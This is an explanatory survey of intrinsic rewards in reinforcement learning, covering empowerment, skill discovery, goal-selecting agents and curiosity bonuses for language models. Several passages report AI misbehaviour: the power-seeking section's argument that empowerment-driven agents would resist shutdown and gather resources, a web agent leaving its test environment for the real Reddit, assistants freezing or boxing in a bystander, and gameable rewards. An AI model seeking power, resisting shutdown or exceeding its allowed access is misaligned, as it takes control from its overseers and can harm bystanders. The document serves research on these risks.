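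The designers choose the agent's horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, and this changes what the agent seeks. In *Empowerment – an Introduction*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note that with a horizon of one step, an agent in a small locked room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps in the 100-square maze, an agent can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and it has no reason to prefer one place to another. They call this lack of preference in an all-powerful agent the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

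An agent can also gain empowerment without moving. In a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues noted that better sensors would let an agent distinguish more of the results of its actions, and better actuators would let it cause more results. They used an evolutionary algorithm to try different sensors and actuators, so a program outside the agent made the changes. Still, of the intrinsic rewards considered so far, empowerment gives an agent the most direct reason to improve its own sensors and actuators.

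### Why exact calculation becomes impractical

With five actions there are 3,125 possible sequences of five steps, about 9.8 million of ten and about 95 trillion of twenty. On a deterministic grid, a program can count the squares within reach. If the results of actions are partly random, it normally uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by treating all the sequences as equally likely, then repeatedly shifts probability towards those with the most distinctive outcomes. The algorithm needs the probability of every outcome for every sequence.

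The program also can't reuse much of its work. In the marsh, Q-learning calculated the value of one square from the value of the next. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that empowerment can't be calculated this way, so each state requires a separate calculation. With camera images, the program has hardly any repeated outcomes to count, the same problem that led to pseudo-counts.

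Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with a lower bound that neural networks can learn:

I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(A | s, s′)

H(A) is the uncertainty about which actions the agent will choose. The decoder, a network q, takes the starting state s and the final state s′ and estimates the probability of each sequence of actions. If the agent's actions have distinct effects, the decoder can identify them from the two states. The bound holds however inaccurate the decoder is, and it becomes exact when the decoder's probabilities are correct.

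Suppose the agent in the corner tries all five actions equally often, so that H(A) is 2.32 bits. An untrained decoder might give every action a probability of ⅕, which makes the average logarithm −2.32 and the bound zero. After training, the decoder can identify the action whenever the agent has moved. Three of the five actions leave the agent where it is, and in those cases the decoder can only give each of the three a probability of ⅓. The average logarithm is now 0.6 × (−1.58) = −0.95, and the bound rises to 1.37 bits.

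That is still less than the true empowerment of 1.58 bits, because two of the five actions the agent chooses from only walk it into walls. The program therefore also trains the choice of actions. If it drops those two and picks the other three equally often, H(A) is 1.58 bits, the decoder is always right, and the bound equals the empowerment. The agent uses these sequences only for planning, to work out how much control a place offers, and doesn't have to carry them out.

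### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Most later systems maximise what Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call *effective* empowerment, the control that an agent's present policy exercises. They distinguish this from *potential* empowerment, the control the agent could have from a state. In their example of a hill that is easier to descend than to climb, an agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the top, where it has the most routes to choose from, while an agent that maximises effective empowerment learns to go down by many different routes. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in complex continuous environments, but methods for effective empowerment already work from camera images.

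The best-known of these is DIAYN, named after its paper, *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018). At the start of each episode, the program gives the policy a randomly chosen number z, which stands for a skill. A second network, the discriminator, sees the states the agent visits and guesses the number. The agent's reward is

reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p(z) is the chance of guessing it blindly. Suppose there are 50 skills. If the discriminator is 90% sure of the right one, the reward is ln(0.9 / 0.02), or about 3.8 nats. If it has no idea, the reward is zero. Each skill therefore has to lead the agent to states that the other skills avoid. The agent also gets a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

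Simulated robots trained this way learned to walk and jump without any task reward. The cheetah learned separate skills for running forwards, running backwards and doing flips. In several standard environments, one of the skills happened to solve the usual task. But the reward doesn't require skills to be useful, only distinct. An agent could earn just as much by learning fifty ways of lying on the floor, provided that the discriminator could tell them apart and the agent's actions varied as much.

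Salge and colleagues hypothesised that empowerment prepares an agent for many different tasks. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for worlds with a finite number of states. In these worlds, high potential empowerment guarantees some minimum ability to adapt to a new task, as long as the possible tasks don't favour some outcomes over others. They also prove that the guarantee can fail in continuous worlds. For example, an agent that can set a dial to any of a million closely spaced positions has about 20 bits of control. But if the reward changes only gradually as the dial turns, all the positions may earn almost the same reward.

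### Keeping options open and seeking power

Money, status and access all increase the number of things an agent can do, and so does staying switched on. An agent that is good at maximising its own empowerment would therefore have a reason to acquire these resources and to resist being switched off. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that an assistant trained to empower itself would be "a general power-seeking agent".

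Some AI safety researchers argue that agents may seek control over their surroundings even without an empowerment reward. The best-known formal result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a single room, and the other leads to a hall where it can enter any one of three rooms, all equally far away. If the designers draw each room's reward at random from the same range, the best room is behind the second door three times out of four. An optimal agent will therefore usually choose the door that leaves it more options. If the single room stands for being switched off, an optimal agent will choose to stay on under most rewards drawn this way.

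As Ji and colleagues summarise it, the result assumes that the environment has certain symmetries and that the reward is uncertain. In the example, the rooms are interchangeable apart from their rewards. Real designers don't draw rewards at random, and a trained agent may be far from optimal. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect many goals to favour keeping options open, but it doesn't show that a particular trained system will keep them open. An empowerment reward doesn't depend on this argument, because it rewards the agent directly for having options.

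Turner's measure of power is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible rewards, which isn't quite the same as empowerment. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that empowerment misses important information about an agent's control beyond the next few steps. But he also conjectures that in certain deterministic worlds, an agent's empowerment sets a minimum for its power, since an agent that can reach many states can at least pick the best of them.

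If empowerment is dangerous, designers could try penalising it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a way to keep an agent out of situations where it could do a lot of damage. They noted that empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, not how much its actions matter. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of control, because it can either press the button or not. A penalty could also backfire, since an agent might smash a vase now to lose the option of smashing it later.

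Nobody has yet built a capable agent that maximises its own potential empowerment, so these worries are untested. The case against such an agent rests on what the reward favours, and the two sides mostly agree about that. They differ more over whether maximising somebody else's empowerment is a safe objective for a machine.

### Maximising a person's empowerment

In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed that a robot should preserve people's empowerment and its own, as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, whose rules about harm and obedience a robot would have to interpret. Locking somebody in a room or injuring them would reduce what the person could do, so the same quantity would cover many kinds of harm.

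Empowerment also offers a way to help people without knowing what they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of a person trying to get down a blocked hallway. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or clear a path and let the person decide where to go. Du and colleagues added a measure of human empowerment to ordinary reinforcement learning to encourage the second kind of help. As far as they knew, theirs was the first empowerment-based method to assist real people successfully.

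Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to programming assistants that suggest the next piece of code. These assistants often begin well but then write something the programmer didn't intend. The researchers reasoned that predictable code gives the programmer little control over how the program turns out, because almost anybody would write the same thing. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

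These stopping points come from a language model's estimates of how likely each piece of existing code was, given the code before it. The assistant trained on the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 97% and 30%, and the threshold is 80%. The first three have a combined probability of 83%, but adding the fourth reduces it to 25%, so the training example ends after the third. The method needs no ratings from people. The training data came from 4,138 programming problems, each with a solution written by another language model.

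In simulations, a language model played the programmer and tried to solve 554 problems. With the new assistants, it solved on average almost three times as many as with assistants trained on continuations of a fixed length. The researchers then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, who compared the new assistant with an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit:

| | Empowerment-trained | Untrained, length-limited |
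|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the participants, 78% said they would rather use the new assistant, and 61% found its suggestions more relevant. With so few people, the 61% result could easily be chance.

The results are encouraging for a method that uses no human feedback, but they are weaker evidence for empowerment itself. The threshold measures how predictable the code is, which gives only an approximate upper limit on the programmer's empowerment. The study didn't measure whether people had more control over the finished program. They may have preferred an assistant that interrupted them less often and made shorter suggestions.

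An assistant that measured empowerment exactly could still go wrong. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes a person in a hub that has a board of lights and doors to several rooms. One assistant makes the light switches work but not the doors, and another does the reverse. With 15 working lights and ten steps, the person can produce 16¹⁰ different sequences of events, which is 40 bits of empowerment. With three rooms and working doors, only 31 sequences are possible, or about 5 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the lights, and the person could never enter a room.

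### Effects on people the assistant isn't helping

An assistant can also empower one person at another's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using small grids with a simulated user, bystander and assistant. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a goal square, which moved once they got there. Boxes and walls blocked some routes. The assistant was trained to help the user, and the researchers separately measured how much the bystander's actions influenced the situation three steps later.

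They compared two kinds of assistant. One maximised the user's effective empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table gives the proportion of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random:

| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
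| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant harmed the bystander in different ways. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stood in it. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because that wouldn't help the user.

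In the last case, the baseline is a random assistant, which would occasionally free the bystander by accident. Leaving the bystander trapped therefore counts as disempowerment, even though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant. The percentages thus include both active interference and failure to help.

Empowerment had lower rates than goal inference in every row, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last two. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, goal inference led it to do so to keep the bystander out of the user's way. Yang and colleagues think the empowerment assistant froze the bystander less often because its calculation assumed the bystander would move at random, and so already allowed for the interference. If so, this simplification partly protected the bystander, and a more realistic model might remove that protection.

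The researchers also tried maximising the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much weight each person gets, and the assistant needs to know what every bystander can do. These problems would be much harder outside a five-by-five grid.

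### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

Empowerment can also be used to measure agents that were trained on something else. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, an estimator for agents that read and write text. Counting outcomes doesn't work well for text, because "the agent is at (1, 2)" and "located at x = 1, y = 2" describe the same state in different words. EELMA first turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

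It then trains two scoring functions to pick out which later observation really followed from the current one, among others taken from different runs. One function knows only the current observation, and the other also knows the agent's action. The estimate is the average difference between their scores:

estimated empowerment = average of [score with the action − score without it]

If knowing the action raises the probability of the page that appeared later from 10% to 40%, that example contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If knowing the action doesn't change the probability, the example contributes 0 bits.

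Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. These worlds were small enough that they could calculate effective empowerment directly, and EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with the calculated values. Legal moves scored higher than illegal ones. When the researchers stopped asking agents to reason step by step before acting, empowerment on the grid fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and performance fell too.

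They then used WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of websites. In three of its four areas, agents with higher empowerment tended to do better at the tasks. There was no such relationship in the fourth, shopping, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. The correlation across the pooled results was only 0.39, but this was higher than for simpler measures, such as how many different pages an agent visited.

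The clearest high-scoring action was logging in. The researchers changed a shop's administration site so that agents had to find a username and password and type them in. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, and invalid ones −0.094. The estimate can be negative, although true empowerment can't. Most of the effect came from the password, which makes sense because a correct username gives no access by itself. The estimator had no prior information that logging in was important, so Song and colleagues suggest using it to detect when an agent gains more access than its operators intended.

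A high empowerment score doesn't always mean that an agent is capable. In customer-service tasks for a shop, where all the models did very badly, smaller models had higher empowerment scores because they made up many different invalid commands and got many different error messages. In WebArena's copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B had fairly high empowerment but did poorly at the tasks. In about 40% of its runs, it had left the test environment and gone to outside websites, including the real Reddit. The empowerment estimate rose when agents logged in to the shop, which was part of the assigned task, but also when they left the test site, which wasn't. An operator using the estimate as an alarm would therefore still have to check whether the agent was allowed to do what it did.

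## Agents that choose their own goals and tasks

Groth and colleagues' robot arm stopped lifting its cube once the result was predictable, because it was rewarded for prediction error, not lifting. An agent can instead set itself a goal, such as putting the cube on a shelf, and earn reward for reaching it. It still earns this reward after the outcome becomes predictable, so it has a reason to practise until it succeeds reliably.

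In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) use the word "autotelic", from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", for agents that generate and select their own goals and learn to reach them. Oudeyer and Kaplan had found this competence-based motivation almost untried.

### One cycle of practice

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a description plus a function that measures how well the agent has achieved it. For the goal of moving a cube across a table, the description could be the target coordinates, (30, 20). The function could give 1 if the cube ends up within 2 cm of that point and 0 otherwise. The policy receives the description as an extra input, so a single network can learn different behaviour for different goals.

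An agent that selects goals by learning progress repeats this cycle:

1. It generates candidate goals, or takes them from a set that its designers supplied.
2. It estimates its learning progress on each goal, which here means the change in its success rate.
3. It selects a goal, usually one on which it is making progress.
4. It practises by acting with that goal as an input to its policy.
5. It checks the result against the goal, then updates its policy and its record of successes.

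A failed attempt can still be useful. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that tries to push an object to the right but pushes it to the left. The agent makes no progress on its goal, but it learns how to push the object left. The program can relabel the attempt with the goal the agent happened to reach, and train on that.

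### Choosing among three goals

Suppose a robot arm has three goals: stacking ten cubes, putting one cube on a shelf, and touching a cube. For each goal, it compares its success rate over the last hundred attempts with its rate over the hundred before. It picks a goal at random a fifth of the time, and otherwise picks each goal with probability proportional to the size of the change in its success rate.

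| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Change in points | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack ten cubes | 0% | 2% | 2 | 14% |
| Put a cube on the shelf | 30% | 50% | 20 | 76% |
| Touch a cube | 98% | 97% | 1 | 10% |

The shelf accounts for 20 of the 23 points of change, or 87%. The chance of selecting it is 0.8 × 87% plus a third of the 20% of picks made at random, or about 76%. Stacking is still too hard for practice to help, and touching is too easy. When the arm can put a cube on the shelf almost every time, the change there shrinks and the arm practices the other tasks more. The random picks let it detect whether stacking has become learnable.

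The rule uses the size of the change but not its direction, so it also responds to forgetting. If the arm's success rate at touching a cube fell from 98% to 70%, the change would be 28 points and the arm would go back to practising that task.

A simpler rule would be to choose goals of medium difficulty, with a success rate near 50%. That works for the shelf, but the agent would also choose to guess coin flips, where its success rate stays at 50% however much it practises. Selecting goals by learning progress avoids both coin flips and the noisy television, because the agent makes no progress on either.

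### Where the agent ends and its designers begin

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals. For the simplest autotelic agents, designers supply everything else, including how goals are described, which goals are possible and the function that checks success. More advanced agents learn some of these too.

By this definition, Agent57 could qualify, because each weighting of novelty against score that its bandit picks amounts to a different goal. The paper that introduced Agent57 doesn't describe it this way, but Colas and colleagues point out that it becomes autotelic if the bandit is counted as part of the agent. The program is the same either way, so calling it autotelic does very little to settle who directs the learning. Asking which parts of the cycle people supplied is more informative.

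These agents are also hard to evaluate. In an ordinary experiment, researchers know the task and can measure how well the agent does it, but an autotelic agent may acquire skills that nobody thought to test. Colas and colleagues suggest measuring how many states the agent reaches, how well it does on goals it hasn't practised, and how fast it learns a new task. They also want people to look for each agent's area of expertise, and they accept that judging whether a skill is interesting is partly subjective. An operator trying to find out what a trained agent can do would face the same difficulty.

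### A robot, two joysticks and a ball

Forestier and colleagues tested goal selection in a two-dimensional simulation, in the game *Minecraft* and on a real humanoid robot. An earlier version of the paper (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) describes the robot's surroundings. The humanoid's left arm could reach two joysticks. One had no effect on anything else, while the other steered a smaller robot that could hit a tennis ball. The ball's speed controlled a ring of lights, and the ball made a sound when it touched the edge of its arena. To make a sound, the humanoid had to use the joystick to make the smaller robot move the ball.

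The program wasn't told that some objects were tools for moving others, or which objects it couldn't control. Two of the objects it couldn't control moved at random, like a cat and a dog playing together, and several others never moved during an attempt.

A typical goal was to make one object follow a particular path. The program used learning progress to choose which object to work on, then picked a goal for that object. It searched its memory for the movement that had come closest to the goal and tried a variation. Each movement lasted five seconds and depended on 32 numbers. The program ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer.

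The robot learned progressively more complex skills, in which control of one object helped it control the next. In the later paper, Forestier and colleagues found that agents free to choose among all the objects learned to control a target object far better than agents that explored only the target. An agent that works only on the ball learns almost nothing until the ball moves, which is the sparse reward problem again. An agent that also practices with the joystick has something to learn earlier and is more likely to move the ball.

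The researchers also wrote a curriculum by hand, using their knowledge of the task, and the robot explored about as efficiently with it. Selecting goals by learning progress saved the work of designing a curriculum but didn't produce a clearly better one. The engineers still defined the kinds of goal the robot could set. Many of those goals were impossible, and the robot had to discover which.

### MAGELLAN and 25,000 goals

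A program can keep a separate success record for each object when there are only a few. This becomes impractical when goals are sentences, because there may be thousands of them, most of which the agent has rarely or never tried. Testing the agent once on each of 25,000 goals takes 25,000 attempts, and the results are out of date as soon as it learns something.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model to predict the agent's success instead. The model reads a goal, estimates the probability that the agent would reach it, and trains on the results of recent attempts. The program also keeps older copies of the model. If the current copy gives a goal a 60% chance of success and an older copy gives it 35%, the estimated learning progress is 25 percentage points. The model treats goals with similar meanings similarly, so an attempt at one goal also changes the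 estimates for others, including goals the agent has never tried.

The agent itself was a small language model with 248 million parameters, which trained by reinforcement learning in a text world called Little-Zoo. Each goal combined an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a set of objects. Growing an animal takes several steps that begin with water and a plant, so without water the goal is impossible. In a set of 25,000 goals, the researchers' proportions work out as follows:

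| Type of goal | Share | Number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 80% | 20,000 |
| Pick up an object | 16% | 4,000 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 800 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 175 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 25 |

Training lasted 500,000 episodes. An agent that picked goals at random would spend about 400,000 of them on impossible goals and only 500 on carnivores.

MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every achievable category. Random selection and a method that tracked progress on each goal separately both fell short. A fourth method, which used groups of goals defined by the researchers, learned faster than MAGELLAN. One of its groups contained all the impossible goals, so the agent could quickly learn to ignore them.

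Gaven and colleagues also tested the predictions on goals that the agent hadn't practised. MAGELLAN's estimates of the success rate were wrong by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for the expert groups. The method with separate records was wrong by 53 points, because it gave every new goal a success rate of zero. MAGELLAN's average error rose to 30 points for goals involving carnivores.

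This is good evidence that an agent can estimate its own progress well enough to organise its practice. But the agent chose its goals from a list that people had compiled, rather than writing any itself, and it worked in an environment where a program could check every result. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small model and controlled environment to open-ended learning in the real world.

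### Absolute Zero: a model that writes its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single pretrained language model writes its own goals. It proposes programming problems and then tries to solve them, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both.

Suppose the model writes a program that doubles a number and adds 3, and picks 4 as the input. The output is 11. The system can turn this into three kinds of problem:

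- Deduction gives the program and the input, and asks for the output.
- Abduction gives the program and the output, and asks for an input that would produce it.
- Induction gives several inputs and outputs with a short description, and asks for the program.

For deduction and abduction, the model gets a few earlier problems as examples and writes a new program and input. The computer runs the program to find the output, and accepts the problem only if the code has valid syntax, passes a safety check and is deterministic. For induction, the model starts from a stored program and writes new inputs and a description. Running the code supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to write them.

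The solver earns reward for correct answers. The proposer earns nothing for a problem the solver always or never gets right. Otherwise, it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, so its reward is highest for problems the solver can only just solve. For example, the proposer earns 0.5 if the solver succeeds in four of eight attempts, and 0.875 if it succeeds in only one.

After this training on exercises it wrote itself, the model did better overall on coding and mathematics benchmarks than comparable models whose reinforcement learning had used tens of thousands of examples that people had selected. However, the "zero data" in the paper's full title applies only to this stage, because the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code during pretraining.

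People also chose the three kinds of problem, the checks, both reward formulas and the number of training rounds. Within those limits, the model determined the content of its own training data, so this is a stronger case of machine-directed learning than a robot choosing among toys.

The proposer's reward has a weakness that a reward for learning progress would avoid. Suppose a program multiplies two enormous numbers and returns whether a middle digit of the product is odd or even. The program is deterministic, so it passes the check. A solver that can't do the multiplication will still guess correctly about half the time, so the proposer will receive a reward of about 0.5 even if the solver learns nothing.

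### What language models choose without a rule

MAGELLAN and Absolute Zero both give a language model a rule for choosing what to practise. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, tested what models choose without such a rule. They used a game with six potions, each requiring two or four ingredients in the right order. Some recipes contained clues to others.

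Players first practised each potion twice. They then had 144 trials in which they chose a potion, tried a recipe and learned whether it had worked. Finally, they took a surprise test on all six potions. Nobody had told them to learn every recipe, and they got no extra payment for doing so.

The researchers compared data from 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models. The models played a text version in which every prompt included the results of earlier trials. One of them, Centaur, is a language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments. All figures are averages:

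| | Correct recipe during free choice | Correct recipe in the surprise test | Chose the same potion again | Chose a two-ingredient potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 62% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 88% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 63% |

GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and kept repeating it. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player who knows exactly one of six recipes would score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive, even though its recipes nearly always failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned almost everything and its choices were the closest to people's, but its test scores varied far less between runs than human scores varied between people.

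Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its success rate during free choice to 99%, but raised its test score to only 32%. The researchers also had a later model, GPT-5.4, use the same kind of web page that people had used. It tended to repeat a potion and recipe whether or not they had worked, and scored 18% in the test. Telling models to act like the student participants made little difference. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves changed little for most models, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate during free choice from 7% to 45%.

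Molinaro and colleagues call repeating a known recipe "reward hacking", which seems a little harsh. Repeating a recipe that works is sensible if a player's aim is to fill flasks, and the instructions gave no other aim. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning effort in the main experiment. The results therefore show what these models tended to choose under these instructions, which may differ from what they could have learned. The researchers add that newer models may behave differently and that copying human choices isn't always desirable.

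Even so, the results suggest that letting a language model set its own curriculum is risky. Several of these models would have practised one easy task indefinitely. A rule based on learning progress would have made them switch tasks, because they could make no further progress on a recipe that always worked.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) removed even the list of goals. He put six commercial models in a continuous loop, with a memory and feedback from their own earlier output, but gave them no task. Across 18 runs, some agents carried out projects over many cycles, some investigated their own thought processes, and others developed theories about their own nature. Some models followed the same pattern in every run, but each model had only three runs on average.

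The models' weights didn't change in Szeider's study. An agent's notes could influence what it did later in the same run, but a new run began with the same model. In MAGELLAN and Absolute Zero, training on the chosen goals changes the model, so a poor choice of goals can affect everything the model does afterwards.

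## Curiosity in language models

Absolute Zero trains a language model on programming problems that the model writes itself. More often, people supply the problems and a program checks the final answers, for example by comparing them with the correct numbers or running tests on code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model can learn only from answers it happens to write, just as the agent in the marsh could learn only from attempts that reached the coin.

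### How a model stops finding new answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. The reward usually comes only at the end of the answer, so it is sparse.

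A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and two of eight answers are right, the right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

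Training therefore strengthens whichever methods succeed early. If a model usually tries coordinates on geometry problems, and this works fairly often, it will use them more and more until it hardly ever tries anything else. It may then never find the method that the hardest problems need. One symptom is entropy collapse, a fall in the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. Entropy is high when many next tokens are about equally likely and low when one is almost certain.

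The survey by Yang and colleagues covers several ways to keep a model exploring. Developers can raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, or reward the model for keeping its entropy high. They can also search through a tree of partial answers, arrange the problems in a curriculum, or add an intrinsic reward.

The older intrinsic rewards are hard to transfer to language models. Pathak's curiosity module predicted what would follow an action, but adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so there is nothing to learn. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) also tried SimHash, which counts visits to groups of similar states, on a model's written reasoning. Most answers landed in the same group or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

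### Curiosity-Driven Exploration

Dai and colleagues instead took their bonuses from the model being trained. Their method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), has two versions. One adds a bonus for answers that the model itself considered improbable:

bonus = −(1/T) × Σ ln π(token | problem and earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and π is the probability the model gave to each token when writing it. The bonus is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is to a model. It is 0.22 if every token had a probability of 80%, and 1.20 if every token had a probability of 30%.

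Nonsense is improbable too. A string of tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each would earn a bonus of 9.2. Dai and colleagues warn that an unlimited bonus could teach a model to write improbable text of low quality, so they cap it at a fraction of the reward for correctness, r:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × bonus)

The designers set all three constants. α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω sets the overall weight and shrinks during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = 1, α = 0.5 and κ = 4, so that the bonus can add at most 0.25:

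| Answer | Reward without a cap | Reward with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 80% per token | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Right, 30% per token | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, 80% per token | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Wrong, 30% per token | −0.40 | −0.75 |
| Nonsense, 0.01% per token | 3.61 | −0.75 |

Without the cap, nonsense would have the highest score in the table. The cap ensures that a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, with unusual right answers scoring highest and confident mistakes lowest. An ordinary entropy bonus doesn't single out confident mistakes, because it depends on the spread of probabilities before the model picks a token and is the same whichever token the model picks.

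The other version of CDE works with PPO, which uses a network called the critic to estimate future reward. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output layers, or heads, on top of one shared language model, and could train each head on a different random part of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of the heads' estimates. Estimates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give a bonus of 0.22 before scaling, while estimates of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give 0.007. This is similar to Plan2Explore's disagreement between models, except that the heads predict reward instead of the next image.

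The program adds this second bonus, with a similar cap, to the advantage at each token rather than to the reward for the whole answer. The bonus can therefore favour a particular step towards text whose value is uncertain. The average disagreement fell steadily during training, much as a count-based bonus would.

Dai and colleagues, who presented the method at the ICLR conference in 2026, report a gain of about 3 points on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam. They trained one model, with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on two years of AIME and two other sets of problems. Scores are the percentage of correct answers:

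| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| GRPO | 20.8 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| GRPO with perplexity bonus | 23.3 | 23.5 | 50.6 |
| PPO | 17.8 | 17.5 | 46.5 |
| PPO with 4 heads | 21.5 | 21.5 | 48.5 |
| PPO with 16 heads | 20.5 | 20.0 | 48.6 |

The ordinary reward for correct answers accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the untrained model. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one extra problem, although each score averages 16 attempts. The perplexity bonus had a larger effect on the share of 2024 problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, which better exploration should increase. That share rose from 41.9% to 48.5%.

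The bonus improved the overall average only when its weight was reduced during training. A constant weight gave an average of 48.2, the same as with no bonus. Reducing the weight linearly gave 48.7, while keeping it high early on and then removing the bonus abruptly gave 50.6. The model's own probabilities determine which answers earn the bonus, but the gain depended on the researchers' decision about when to phase it out or end it.

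Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference eventually disappeared. The perplexity bonus also preserved this difference throughout training, so the model's confidence remained a useful sign of whether an answer was right.

### Rewarding certainty, or every answer

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes Intuitor, a method with nearly the opposite reward. It rewards the model only for self-certainty, a measure of how confident the model is in its tokens, averaged over the answer, so nobody has to supply correct answers. The paper reports that Intuitor did as well on mathematical reasoning as GRPO with correct answers, and sometimes generalised better to other tasks, such as writing code.

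Rewarding improbable answers and rewarding confidence are both reported to improve models' performance in mathematics. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, describe a wider disagreement. Some researchers think that a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and makes mistakes mainly because it is uncertain as it writes, so training should make it more confident. Others reply that this makes a model settle too early on what it can already do. Unlike the method that rewards improbable answers, Intuitor has no correct answers to stop it from reinforcing a confident mistake. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether maximising average self-certainty gives lasting improvement, and proposes comparing certainty between answers and using the result selectively.

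Yu and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning can make some models better at mathematics even when the rewards are spurious, apparently by bringing out reasoning the models learned in pretraining. So better test scores may not show that either reward works for the reason its inventors give.
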